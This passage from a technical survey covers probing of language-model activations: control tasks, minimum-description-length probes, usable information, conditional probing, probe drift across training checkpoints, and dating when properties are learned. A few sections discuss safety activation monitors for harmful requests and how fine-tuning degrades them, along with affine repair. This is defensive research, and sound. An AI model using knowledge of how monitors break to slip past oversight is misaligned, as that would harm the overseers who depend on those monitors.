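The four probes score nearly the same on the real task but very differently on the control task. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy on the real task by a tenth of a point, so the larger probe had more capacity than that task required. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not consistently help.

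Simple probes compare less favourably on a harder task, finding which word each word depends on. A probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3%, and a bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0%. In the control task, each word was randomly assigned to always point to itself, to the first word or to the last word. The probe with a hidden layer scored 93.0% there, for a selectivity of −0.7, and the bilinear probe scored 82.4%, for a selectivity of 6.6. Hewitt and Liang conclude that a bilinear probe may be unable to extract some information about sentence structure, so the most selective probe is not always the right one.

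A control accuracy of 71.2% shows how much the probe could memorise if nothing else worked. It does not mean that the probe got 71.2% of the real tags by memorising, so selectivity, which subtracts control accuracy from the score, is not the part of the score that comes from the network.

The control score also depends on the network. Hewitt and Liang fitted the same linear probe to both LSTM layers and to an untrained LSTM on top of ELMo's trained word layer:

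| Activations | Real parts of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The probe on ELMo's second layer scored only 0.3 points higher than the probe on the untrained network. But words are harder to identify from that layer than from the untrained network, so its probe must get its accuracy from something else, probably a representation of grammar. In this case, the control task reveals learning that the untrained baseline misses.

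The same dependence is a problem when selectivity is plotted over training. If a network gradually discards the identity of words, the control score falls and selectivity rises, even if grammar becomes no easier to read. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a related objection. It introduces a method that trains a prompt to make the language model itself produce the labels. This method scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper had indicated the opposite. The paper suggests that a pretrained network can help with random labels too, so the control score does not depend on the probe alone. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the property. Given these results, that claim is too strong unless one has also checked how the control score changed.

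A control task has to imitate the shortcut the probe might take, which is not always word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will let the model solve the task when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by recognising an activation's position. One control therefore gives all activations from the same position one random label. A second control shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks the link to individual activations. The probes beat this second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone can't explain their scores.

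### Measuring the effort as well as the result

Zhang and Bowman found a clearer difference between trained and untrained networks when they gave the probe less data, and Hewitt and Liang found one when they made the probe smaller. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure that accounts for both the amount of data and the size of the probe. Suppose Alice has a set of activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe can easily predict the labels from the activations, she can send a short message. But Bob does not have the probe, so the message must also include the bits needed to describe it.

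In the online code, Alice and Bob agree on a type of probe and a way of training it. Alice sends the first small portion of the labels without any compression. Both then train the same probe on that portion, and she uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_{θᵢ}(labels of portion i+1 | their activations)

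where K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the size of the first portion and θᵢ are the probe's weights after i portions. The sum adds up the probe's losses on each new portion as its training set grows from 0.1% of the data to half of it. A probe that needs many examples makes expensive predictions early on, even if it is accurate in the end.

A second version, the variational code, sends the probe's weights explicitly. Its length is

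KL(β ‖ α) − E_{θ∼β} Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | hᵢ)

Here α is a distribution over the weights that both sides agree on beforehand, and β is the distribution Alice fits. The first term is the code length needed to tell Bob how β differs from α, and the second is the code length of the labels yᵢ given the activations hᵢ. Fitting this probe also removes units that would add more to the first term than they save in the second. On ELMo's first LSTM layer, two hidden layers of 1,000 units each shrank to 55 and 35 units for real parts of speech, but only to 272 and 260 for the control task.

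Voita and Titov used a non-linear probe that Hewitt and Liang had found unselective:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control (%) | Online code, real / control (thousand bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Word layer | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| First LSTM layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| Second LSTM layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

Encoding the labels without any prediction would take about 5.2 million bits. At the word layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, yet the random tags took almost twice as many bits to encode. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on that layer. Accuracy was no higher on the real task in eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real task in all ten. Changing the random seed also changed how the two LSTM layers ranked by accuracy, but not how they ranked by code length.

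In a second experiment, they replaced the weights of ELMo's LSTM layers with random ones and kept the trained word layer. Their figures make it possible to estimate how much of what the LSTM layers add is due to training. For parts of speech, the code took 462 thousand bits with the word layer alone, 294 with random layers on top and 192 with ELMo's trained first layer. The random layers therefore achieved 168 of the 270 thousand bits saved, or 62%. The last two columns give this share for four properties, calculated from accuracy and from the online code:

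| Property | Accuracy: word layer / random / trained (%) | Random layers' share of the accuracy gain | Random layers' share of the bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency | 80.9 / 90.3 / 94.0 | 72% | 68% |
| Part of speech | 91.3 / 95.7 / 97.8 | 68% | 62% |
| Semantic role | 81.1 / 84.4 / 91.9 | 31% | 9% |
| Type of phrase | 75.9 / 77.6 / 86.4 | 16% | 12% |

Most of the improvement over the word layer needed no training of the LSTM layers for parts of speech and dependencies, but did need it for semantic roles and phrases. Accuracy and code length agree closely on three of the four properties, so accuracy is often good enough when the baseline is an untrained network. Code length matters most for semantic roles, where accuracy makes the untrained layers look about three times as useful as code length does.

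### Is there a reason to prefer a weak probe?

All these corrections penalise a probe for being powerful. Pimentel and colleagues reject this penalty and argue for using the strongest probe available. They see no difference between a probe that has learned the task and activations that encode the property.

They also object that the control task always gives a word the same tag, whereas in English a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best possible solution to the control task is therefore a lookup table that returns the tag seen in training, or the most common tag if the word is new. Rewarding selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at lookup, even though knowing a language involves a lot of memorising, including its words.

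Pimentel and colleagues do want a baseline. They compare the activations R with a version c(R) that keeps only the identity of the word, and define the gain for a property T as

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

When they probed BERT for dependency types in eleven languages, using strong probes, they estimated this gain at no more than 12% of the total uncertainty in any language. But they point out that with perfect probes the gain would measure only how much a sentence's context reveals about a word's grammar, which is a fact about the language and not about the network.

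A reply is to change what counts as information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, which the first section mentioned, starts from a chosen set V of permitted probes. The uncertainty that remains about a property Y after reading the activations R is the lowest loss that any probe in the set can reach:

H_V(Y | R) = inf_{f ∈ V} E[−log f(R)[Y]]

where f(R)[Y] is the probability that probe f gives to the true answer. The usable information is the reduction in uncertainty compared with a probe that sees nothing:

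I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

If V contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, the numbers a and b provide 0 bits of usable information about whether they are equal, because the best linear probe by this measure ignores both and assigns 50% probability to each answer. Their product ab provides 1 bit. Mutual information is 1 bit in both cases, so only usable information increases when a layer computes ab.

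Hewitt's *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* gives the example of boxes that receive hard logical puzzles. One box returns the solution in an unfamiliar two-word code, and another returns a serial number unique to each puzzle. Both outputs determine the answer, so mutual information treats them alike. But only the first box has solved the puzzle, and a very simple decoder is enough to show this. On this view, restricting the probe is a way of stating a hypothesis about how the network stores the property.

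The dispute is therefore partly about which question researchers want a probe to help answer. Ivanova and colleagues recommend an unrestricted probe for testing whether a property is predictable, and a restricted one for testing whether later layers could use it. The usable-information view is better suited to observing learning, because learning changes how easily a property can be read. But it doesn't determine which set of probes, V, to choose. Using linear probes is a convention, and two researchers who choose different sets can correctly report different amounts of information in the same layer.

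### Conditional probing

Subtracting a baseline can mislead even with a suitable probe. Hewitt describes activations that identify a word's part of speech only when that part of speech is unusual for the word, such as "record" used as a verb, and are zero otherwise. In his example, a probe on the words alone tags 75% correctly and a probe on these activations tags 25%. The difference is −50 points, even though the activations identify the part of speech in exactly the cases the first probe gets wrong.

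Conditional probing avoids this by giving one probe the baseline B and another probe both B and the activations. With the loss as the measure of performance, the difference between them is

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

In the example, the second probe gets everything right, and the activations score 25 points. Their score no longer drops when they lack information that the words already provide.

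Hewitt and his co-authors used this in 2021 to test whether probes do better on ELMo's first layer than on its second because words are easier to identify there. When both probes also received the word layer, the difference in part-of-speech information between the two layers shrank by about half, so word identity explained about half of the difference. In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information missing from the input layer remained readable in much deeper layers than ordinary baselines had suggested.

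For a network in training, B could also be the same layer's activations before the first training step. The result would be the usable information that training has added, with no penalty for discarding random features. However, the combined probe has twice as many inputs, so it overfits more easily and needs more data.

### Changing what the instructions mean

Predicting random tags is an artificial task, and it may be harder for a probe than the real one for reasons unrelated to the network. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs*, devised a control with the same kind of structure as the real task. They trained a transformer on short programs that steer a robot around a grid. Each program came with a few examples of the grid before and after the program ran, but not the states in between. As the model generated programs, a probe used its activations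 to predict these intermediate states, such as which way the robot was facing. The probe became more accurate as the model trained.

The model's activations may have tracked the robot. But they may instead have recorded only the instructions written so far, and the probe may have learned from its own training examples what each instruction does. Comparing against an untrained model can't rule out the second explanation, because training may only have made the record of the instructions clearer.

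Jin and Rinard therefore changed what the instructions meant, for example by making the right-turn instruction stand for a different action. They worked out which states the same programs would pass through under the new meanings, and fitted new probes to predict those states from the same activations. If the activations only recorded the instructions, a probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the old ones. The new probes did clearly worse, so the model must have done part of the interpreting itself.

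The new meanings have to do more than relabel the answers. If the robot always starts facing north, exchanging left and right turns only exchanges east and west in the answer, and a probe could do as well as before by swapping two of its outputs. If the starting direction varies, the new answer also depends on that direction, and swapping outputs no longer works. The new meanings should also be about as hard to compute as the old ones. Even then, the gap between the two scores may understate the model's contribution, because the model's record of the true state can still help the probe predict the altered one. The result concerns what the activations encode, and only an intervention could show whether the model uses that information.

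### A worked example

Suppose a researcher fits a new linear probe for parts of speech to the same layer of a language model before training, at an early checkpoint and at a late one. Because each probe is new, drift in the encoding can't affect the scores. The scores in this example are invented.

| | Untrained | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the activations (%) | 84 | 90 | 93 |
| Probe on the input words only (%) | 88 | 88 | 88 |
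| Control task on the activations (%) | 70 | 62 | 80 |
| Probe on words and activations together (%) | 90 | 94 | 94 |
| *Gain over the untrained network (points)* | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| *Gain over the input words (points)* | −4 | 2 | 5 |
| *Selectivity (points)* | 14 | 28 | 13 |
| *Conditional gain over the input words (points)* | 2 | 6 | 6 |

When the model seems to have learned parts of speech depends on the baseline. The raw scores, 90% at the early checkpoint and 93% at the late one, suggest that it knew nearly everything by the early checkpoint. Subtracting the untrained model's 84% leaves gains of 6 and 9 points, which suggests that two-thirds of the learning happened by then. But the words alone are enough to score 88%, and subtracting that leaves gains of 2 and 5 points, which suggests that most of the learning happened after the early checkpoint.

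The control task casts doubt on that late progress. Its score rises from 62% to 80%, which means the words have become much easier to identify from the activations, perhaps because the layer increasingly prepares the model's prediction of a word. The probe may have gained its last 3 points by recognising more words, with no better information about their context. Selectivity falls to 13 points, slightly below the untrained network, but the fall comes entirely from the higher control score, so it is not evidence that the model has lost what it learned.

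The conditional gain separates the two explanations because every probe receives the words as input. It rises from 2 points to 6 by the early checkpoint and then stays there. In this example, everything the probes can detect about how context determines a word's part of speech was present by that checkpoint, and the later rise in the raw score came from word identity.

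## Does a probe fitted at one stage of training still work at a later one?

The worked example in the previous section used a new probe at every checkpoint. Reusing a frozen probe avoids the refitting, but it can fail if training changes how the network encodes a property, even when a new probe could still read that property.

### Rotation, translation and loss

Suppose a layer has only two activations, and inputs belong to class A or class B. At first, activations for class A cluster around (1, 0) and those for class B around (−1, 0), with a standard deviation of 0.4 in every direction. The best linear probe predicts A whenever the first activation is positive, and it is right 99% of the time.

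Further training then rotates the centres to (0, 1) and (0, −1). The classes are as far apart as before, so a new probe that reads the second activation is also right 99% of the time. But the first activation no longer depends on the class, so the frozen probe does no better than guessing.

In a translation, both classes shift together, for example to (4, 0) and (2, 0). The frozen probe then labels every input A, although a cut-off at 3 would separate the classes. The score can also fall because the classes have become harder to separate. If the centres move to (0.2, 0) and (−0.2, 0) and the spread stays the same, the classes overlap and no probe can do well.

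| Change | Frozen probe, accuracy (%) | Frozen probe, AUROC | Refitted probe, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 1.00 | 99 |
| Rotation by 45° | 96 | 0.99 | 99 |
| Rotation by 90° | 50 | 0.50 | 99 |
| Translation by (3, 0) | 50 | 1.00 | 99 |
| Loss, centres at (±0.2, 0) | 69 | 0.76 | 69 |

A translation adds the same amount to every score the frozen probe gives, so the ranking of the inputs doesn't change. AUROC depends only on that ranking, so it stays at 1.00 while accuracy drops to 50%. The 45° rotation lowers accuracy by only three points because the classes are well separated, so a frozen probe can still work after a large change in the encoding.

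In general, suppose training changes every activation vector h into

h′ = M h + t

where M is a matrix and t a fixed shift. If M has an inverse, a new probe with weights w′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀw and offset b′ = b − w′ · t gives exactly the scores that the old probe gave before the change. So a refitted linear probe can undo a translation as well as the invertible linear changes discussed earlier. If its score still falls, the property has become harder to read linearly.

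### How well do frozen probes last?

In the reinforcement-learning experiment in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, each prompt paired several names with one-word tasks, added distracting text and then asked for one name's task. Linear probes used the activations at the end of the prompt to predict the right task. The frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of refitted probes fell only to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss.

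The paper warns against attributing half the drop to rotation and half to lost information. The example with two activations shows one reason. Halving the distance between the classes lowers a frozen probe's accuracy from 99% to 89%, and so does rotating them by 60°. If both happen, the frozen probe falls to 73% and a refitted one to 89%. The gap is 16 points, although rotation alone lowers accuracy by only 10, because a rotation lowers accuracy more when the classes are closer together. In the real experiment, translation could also have contributed to the gap.

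Even the decline in the refitted score is uncertain. In another test on the same training run, with ten pairs in each prompt, a refitted probe showed no trend over 2,400 steps.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found that refitting the probes recovered much more. Duan fitted linear probes to two chat models, with about 2 and 7 billion parameters, and froze them. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal information, and distinguished unsafe requests from those that only looked unsafe. Duan then modified the models in twelve ways and retested the probes across 2,520 combinations of model, probe, modification, layer and random seed.

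Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, lowered the frozen probe's AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 16 of 840 combinations. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the existing weights, lowered it by that much in 43% of combinations, and fine-tuning a quantized model did so in 54%. In 42 cases that Duan examined further, retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Since a translation doesn't affect AUROC, most of these losses must have come from changes in direction.

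The damage also depended on the property being probed. Across all modifications, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of combinations for personal information, but in only 8% for telling unsafe requests from harmless ones that resemble them. The unsafe-request probe still worked well even when the fine-tuning concerned refusals, so retraining a behaviour doesn't necessarily break a probe for something closely related. Duan suggests that personal information is a narrow feature, which may occupy directions that fine-tuning easily displaces, but this is a guess because the study did not trace which directions moved.

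Some frozen probes keep working through much longer training. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, a non-linear probe fitted to the language model Apertus-8B at step 400,000 still had an AUROC of 0.74 at step 2,627,000. The AUROC of a different kind of probe, which learns adjustments to the model's weights, fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints. According to the paper, this happens because the adjustments become obsolete as the weights they modify keep changing.

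*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful prompts kept working on distilled models, which learn from another model's outputs, even though the representation had rotated. As in the 45° example, finding out whether the old probe still works requires testing it, not just measuring the rotation.

### Repairing a frozen probe without labels

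In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that probes fitted to a network fell to near-chance performance within 1,500 further training steps in all three runs. Probes also failed when Dingeto moved them between networks that had started from different random weights, in all six pairs. An affine map (a matrix multiplication followed by a fixed shift) restored the probes' original performance in all nine cases, so the information was still there.

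To fit such a map, one runs the same inputs through the old and the new checkpoint. Each input i gives a pair of activation vectors, hᵢ from the old checkpoint and hᵢ′ from the new one. A standard way to choose the matrix A and shift c is to minimise

Σ ‖A hᵢ′ + c − hᵢ‖²

The researcher then applies the frozen probe to A h′ + c instead of h′. Only fitting the original probe requires labels, because the map's target is the old activation, not the property. Dingeto used about 7,000 pairs to fit the map. That is plenty for the small transformers in many of Dingeto's experiments, whose layers have 256 activations, because each output of the map has only 257 parameters.

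The map and the frozen probe together form a single linear probe on the new activations:

w · (A h′ + c) + b = (Aᵀw) · h′ + (w · c + b)

If the repair works, the property must still be linearly readable at the new checkpoint. The repair can't outperform the best possible refitted linear probe. It requires the old checkpoint and a suitable set of inputs. If none of the inputs contains personal information, for example, the fit may get the direction for personal information wrong.

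Dingeto also tested simpler maps. The best pure rotation recovered about half of the lost accuracy, and recovering nearly all of it required stretching or shearing along 16 to 64 directions. A shear slides points sideways by an amount that depends on their height, which no rotation can undo. So "rotation" is only a rough description of what happens to real networks. But this comparison covered three cases, and only one involved further training of the same network.

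Duan tested the same kind of repair in 216 combinations, of which 111 needed repair, and the map repaired all 111. The criterion was lenient, requiring the map to regain only half of the lost AUROC, but it often regained much more. Fine-tuning had lowered the AUROC for personal information by 0.13 to 0.15, and the map brought it back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs made the probes worse, so the repair depended on matching each input's old and new activations.

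The repair is less complete when a network has lost some of what the probe reads. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) studied image classifiers that learned a series of tasks. A linear map restored most of the probes' accuracy on an earlier task, but it restored all of it with only one of the training methods tested. With some methods, recovery also declined slightly as the network learned more tasks. Most of the apparent forgetting was therefore a change in how the network encoded the earlier task, and the rest was a loss of information that a linear probe could read.

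Dingeto gives a clearer example of a network losing linearly readable information. Pythia-160M, a small language model, was first trained with extra outputs that kept 64 common words readable from its activations. When training continued without those outputs, the AUROC of refitted probes for two groups of these words fell from 0.98 and 0.99 to 0.83 and 0.85 within 250 steps, and to 0.79 and 0.81 after 2,000 steps, close to the values for a network that had never had the extra outputs. Because the probes were refitted, drift can't explain the decline, and no affine map could have reversed it.

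### Measuring how the encoding changes

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, measures the change in encoding in two ways. Direction stability compares the direction v that separates two classes before and after training:

stability = (v_old · v_new) / (‖v_old‖ ‖v_new‖)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it is 1 if the direction is unchanged and 0 if the new one is at right angles to the old. Representation drift compares the activations themselves and ignores the classes:

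drift = 1 − mean over inputs x of cos(h_old(x), h_new(x))

Applied to the class centres in the example with two activations, these measures give:

| Change | Direction stability | Representation drift |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 90° | 0 | 1 |
| Translation by (3, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Loss, centres at (±0.2, 0) | 1 | 0 |

Neither measure detects the loss, because the classes have moved closer together without changing direction. Drift also has the same value for the rotation and the translation. Both measures therefore need to be read alongside probe scores.

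Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, with a public version trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The inputs were 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions. Averaged over the 28 layers, direction stability was 0.453 for the difference between the class means and 0.445 for the weights of a fitted probe. Drift rose from 0.013 in the first layer to 0.511 in the last. New probes still separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC of 1.00.

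A stability of 0.45 corresponds to an angle of about 63°, but it is hard to say how much this matters. Nabi reports how well new probes do on the trained model, but not how well the old direction works there. The classes are so easy to separate that many directions may do it almost perfectly. Even within one checkpoint, the cosine between the probe's weights and the difference of the class means averaged only about 0.85. Nabi also notes that there was no comparison with directions unrelated to the task, so we can't tell whether this direction moved more than others. We also can't tell when the change happened, because there was only one trained checkpoint.

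Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Chronicles*, followed such changes through a whole training run. They probed MultiBERT at 58 checkpoints over 2 million steps, for five random seeds and nine tasks, including parts of speech, named entities and sentiment. The weight vectors of a linear probe, one for each class, together span a subspace. To compare two probes, the team took perpendicular unit vectors spanning each subspace as the columns of matrices Q₁ and Q₂. The singular values σᵢ of Q₁ᵀQ₂ give the angles between the subspaces:

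θᵢ = arccos σᵢ

An angle of 0° means that the subspaces share a direction, and 90° means that a direction in one is perpendicular to the other.

Scores on most tasks rose steeply between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, while the subspaces turned by about 45° from one checkpoint to the next. At the end of training, the subspaces were still turning by 5° to 20° between checkpoints, although scores on many tasks had been nearly flat for a long time. The slowdown per training step was even greater, because the early checkpoints were about 700 steps apart on average and the later ones about 70,000. Some of the turning may come from the probe fits, since a direction that barely affects the loss can vary from one fit to the next.

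The information also moved between layers. Between steps 100 and 1,000, the most useful layers for all nine tasks were in the lower half of the network. These shifted upwards until about step 10,000, then differed by task, with topic information settling in lower layers and sentiment information in higher ones. A frozen probe on a single layer can therefore fail because the property has become easier to read from another layer.

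At the same training step, networks with different random seeds had subspaces more than 80° apart, even though the tasks were readable at similar depths. This agrees with Dingeto's finding that probes don't transfer between seeds. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues warn that probing a single checkpoint can be misleading about how the finished network represents a property. Methods that try to remove a bias by deleting a direction from the activations have the same problem if the direction comes from an earlier checkpoint.

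### Reading frozen and refitted curves together

| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | What one can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Stays high | Stays high | The old way of reading the property still works, though the rest of the layer may have changed. |
| Falls | Stays high | The encoding changed, but the property is still linearly readable. If the frozen probe's AUROC holds up, the main cause is probably a translation. |
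| Falls | Falls less | Linear readability declined and the encoding probably changed, but the gap doesn't show how much each contributed. |
| Falls | Falls equally | Linear readability declined, with no sign that the old probe is out of date. |
| Stays flat | Rises | The property became easier to read in a way that the old probe misses. |

If the frozen probe scores higher than the refitted one, the problem is probably in the refitting. Refitting could have produced the frozen probe's weights, so a worse score suggests too few examples, too much regularisation or a fit that has not converged.

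Refitted probes carry the opposite risk of hiding a change that matters. In the 90° rotation, refitted probes would score 99% at every checkpoint, but anything that still relied on the old direction, such as a safety monitor or a later layer that had not adapted, would fail. In the reinforcement-learning run with ten pairs per prompt, the model's own accuracy fell from 0.590 to 0.510 while the refitted probe showed no trend.

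*Represented but misread* (2026) found that the position of the probe also matters. It compared language models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Probe results changed little at the positions of the text that the models had to judge. At the last position of the prompt, where the answer forms, they showed a deficit that grew in deeper layers. Probes trained and tested on the same version of a model could still recover the information there, though in four of the six model families they did so less well on at least one set of texts after post-training.

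Fitting a probe at each checkpoint and testing it on all the others gives a fuller record. *Fast and Accurate Probing* did this for its later checkpoints. If the results are put in a grid with a row for each fitted probe and a column for each tested checkpoint, the diagonal is the refitted curve and each row is a frozen curve. Seven checkpoints take seven fits and 49 tests. A block of high scores marks a period in which the probes are interchangeable, and a sharp edge between two blocks shows when the old probes stopped working.

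## Can a probe tell when something was learned?

A curve of probe scores does not contain a date. To get one, researchers apply a rule, and they usually look for the onset, the first checkpoint at which the score passes a threshold and stays above it. The choice of threshold can reverse the order in which a network appears to learn two properties, as in this example with invented scores:

| Training step | 0 | 1k | 2k | 4k | 8k | 16k |
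|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Property B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

With a threshold of 0.60, A's onset is at step 1k and B's is at step 4k, so A comes first. If onset is instead defined as reaching 97% of the total improvement, B comes first. Both scores improve by 0.40, so the threshold is 0.50 + 0.97 × 0.40 = 0.888, which B passes at 8k and A at 16k. Both orderings are valid, because A starts to rise earlier and B nearly finishes earlier.

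The order reverses because the curves cross between steps 2k and 4k. A comes first at any threshold up to 0.70, and B comes first at any threshold above 0.76 and up to 0.89, so it helps to repeat the comparison at several thresholds. If one curve stays above another at every checkpoint, no fixed threshold can put the lower one first, but a threshold relative to each curve's own best score can. The RoBERTa study used a measure of this kind. For example, a score that rises straight from 0.50 to 0.75 and stays there reaches its best value before one that rises from 0.50 to 0.80 and later to 0.95, even though it is never higher.

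### Word categories in Pythia's output weights

He, Shen and colleagues (2026) used an explicit onset rule to date when broad word categories became readable in Pythia, a family of open language models with many published checkpoints, in *Learning to Read Out*. They probed the weights of the output matrix, which they call the readout, instead of activations. The readout has one row of weights w for each token, and the model scores the token by the weighted sum h · w, where h is the model's final activations. They trained linear probes to classify from a token's row whether the token belonged to a category, such as nouns for animals. The categories came from WordNet, a lexical database, and 35 of them had enough tokens to probe.

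The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on tokens inside the category and on tokens outside it, so a probe that always answers "no" gets 0.50. The onset was the first of three successive checkpoints with a score of at least

max(0.55, A(0) + 0.05)

where A(0) is the score before training. The second term keeps a category that the probe can already read from random weights from getting an early date. The three-checkpoint requirement guards against a single lucky score.

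In the 160-million-parameter model, the median score rose from 0.50 to 0.87. All 35 onsets fell between steps 128 and 1,000 of a 143,000-step run, 19 of them at step 256. To check that the probes were detecting the categories, He and colleagues also fitted probes to random sets of tokens that matched each category in frequency, length and other surface traits, and to labels shuffled among similar tokens. By step 512, 33 categories scored above the 95th percentile of both baselines, and by step 1,000 all 35 did.

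Another control predicted the categories from the surface traits alone, and the median category's probe score exceeded this control's only from step 512 onwards. The 19 onsets at step 256 may therefore partly reflect information about how common or how long a word is. The onset rule can't exclude this, because it compares each score only with its own starting value.

One of the 35 dates, the one for nouns for relations, was false. Variants of a word, such as "dog" and "Dog", are separate tokens, and the original split could put one in the probe's training set and the other in its test set. When He and colleagues kept variants together, balanced accuracy for that category stayed at 0.50 at every checkpoint. The category had only 24 tokens, about 8 of them in the test set, so getting one more test token right raised balanced accuracy by about 6 points, more than the rule required. Requiring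 three successive checkpoints does little to prevent this kind of error, because the same tokens are in the test set each time. The early rise barely changed for the other categories.

The study also shows why dates based on a model's answers can differ from dates based on probes. By step 512, a linear probe on the last activations of Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model could identify almost perfectly whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, but the model's own choice between "is" and "are" was still at chance. The model's answers also depend on the readout, which was still learning. When He and colleagues took activations from step 256 of the 1-billion-parameter model and combined them with the readout from step 1,000, the loss fell by 1.50. With activations from step 512, it fell by only 0.15.

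They then trained small models that differed only in the output matrix's learning rate. A higher rate narrowed the early gap between the probe and the model's answers, with little effect on the final loss. Each setting had only one run, but the result suggests that when answers are used to date something learned early in training, the date partly reflects how fast the output matrix learns. A gap is not always evidence of learning, since on a task about who receives an object in a sentence, the probe already scored 0.93 before the model was trained.

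### Four onsets in OLMo-2

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, probed 37 early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, one every 1,000 training steps from step 0 to step 36,000. The probes had to distinguish the two sentences in each pair, and there were four kinds of pair. The onset was the first checkpoint at which mean accuracy across all 16 layers reached 0.70. The table also gives the accuracy of a bag-of-words classifier, whose only input is which words a sentence contains.

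| What distinguishes the pair | Example | Bag of words | Onset (step) | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A morally loaded word | "betrayed" or "greeted" the woman | 0.86 | 1,000 | 0.96 |
| Sentiment | "excellent" or "terrible" food | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.98 |
| Moral meaning in context | lied to "protect" or "humiliate" her brother | 0.63 | 5,000 | 0.77 |
| Grammar | handed "the finished" or "finished the" report | 0.59 | 6,000 | 0.77 |

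The order of the onsets may only reflect how well individual words predict the labels, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges, because the bag-of-words scores follow the same order. The onsets therefore don't establish that the model learned moral words first, then moral meaning, then grammar. They are also hard to compare because the fixed threshold is far below the final accuracy on the first two tasks and close to it on the last two. Probes on the last two tasks had to complete much more of their rise before they counted as having started.

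Reblitz-Richardson therefore relies on a different test for moral meaning. The pairs came in four constructions, which varied the motive for an action, its target, its consequence or the roles of the people involved. A probe was trained on three constructions and tested on the fourth, which shared almost no contrasting words with the others. Its accuracy was 0.55 before training, 0.67 at step 2,000 and 0.78 at step 5,000, and it levelled off near 0.82 around step 9,000. A bag-of-words classifier reached only about 0.60 on the same test.

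This is good evidence that the probe did more than memorise words, but weaker evidence that the model combined their meanings. A bag-of-words classifier treats "humiliate" and "guilty" as unrelated, whereas a language model may represent both as negative. A probe could then transfer from one construction to another by relying on the tone of single words. Transfer also passed the bag-of-words score at step 2,000, the same checkpoint as sentiment onset. Pairs such as giving bread to a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger are harder to explain by tone alone. Repeating the transfer test on the model's input word vectors would show how much of the score depends on context.

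### Where false dates come from

An onset at step 4k means the score crossed the threshold between that checkpoint and the one before. If the invented example had checkpoints only at steps 0, 4k and 16k, both properties would have an onset of 4k with a threshold of 0.60. Spacing also changes how much training is covered when a score stays above the threshold for several checkpoints. Among the 32 Pythia checkpoints that He and colleagues used, three successive ones can span 384 steps early in training (128, 256 and 512) or 27,000 at the end.

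Smoothing can make the estimated date of learning earlier or later. Averaging property B's score at step 2k with its two neighbours gives (0.50 + 0.55 + 0.85)/3 = 0.63, so B passes 0.60 at 2k even though its unsmoothed score there is 0.55. Averaging each score with the two before it instead delays the point at which B passes 0.80, from step 4k to 16k.

Changing the random seed can shift a probe's onset as much as changing the task. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the probing for moral meaning with four seeds, which changed how the sentences were split and how the probes were initialized. The network was the same each time, but the onset came at step 4,000 for two seeds and at step 7,000 for the other two. The average curve crossed the threshold at step 5,000, which was not the onset for any of the four seeds. Grammar was probed with only one seed and had its onset at step 6,000, so we can't tell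 which of the two tasks has the earlier onset.

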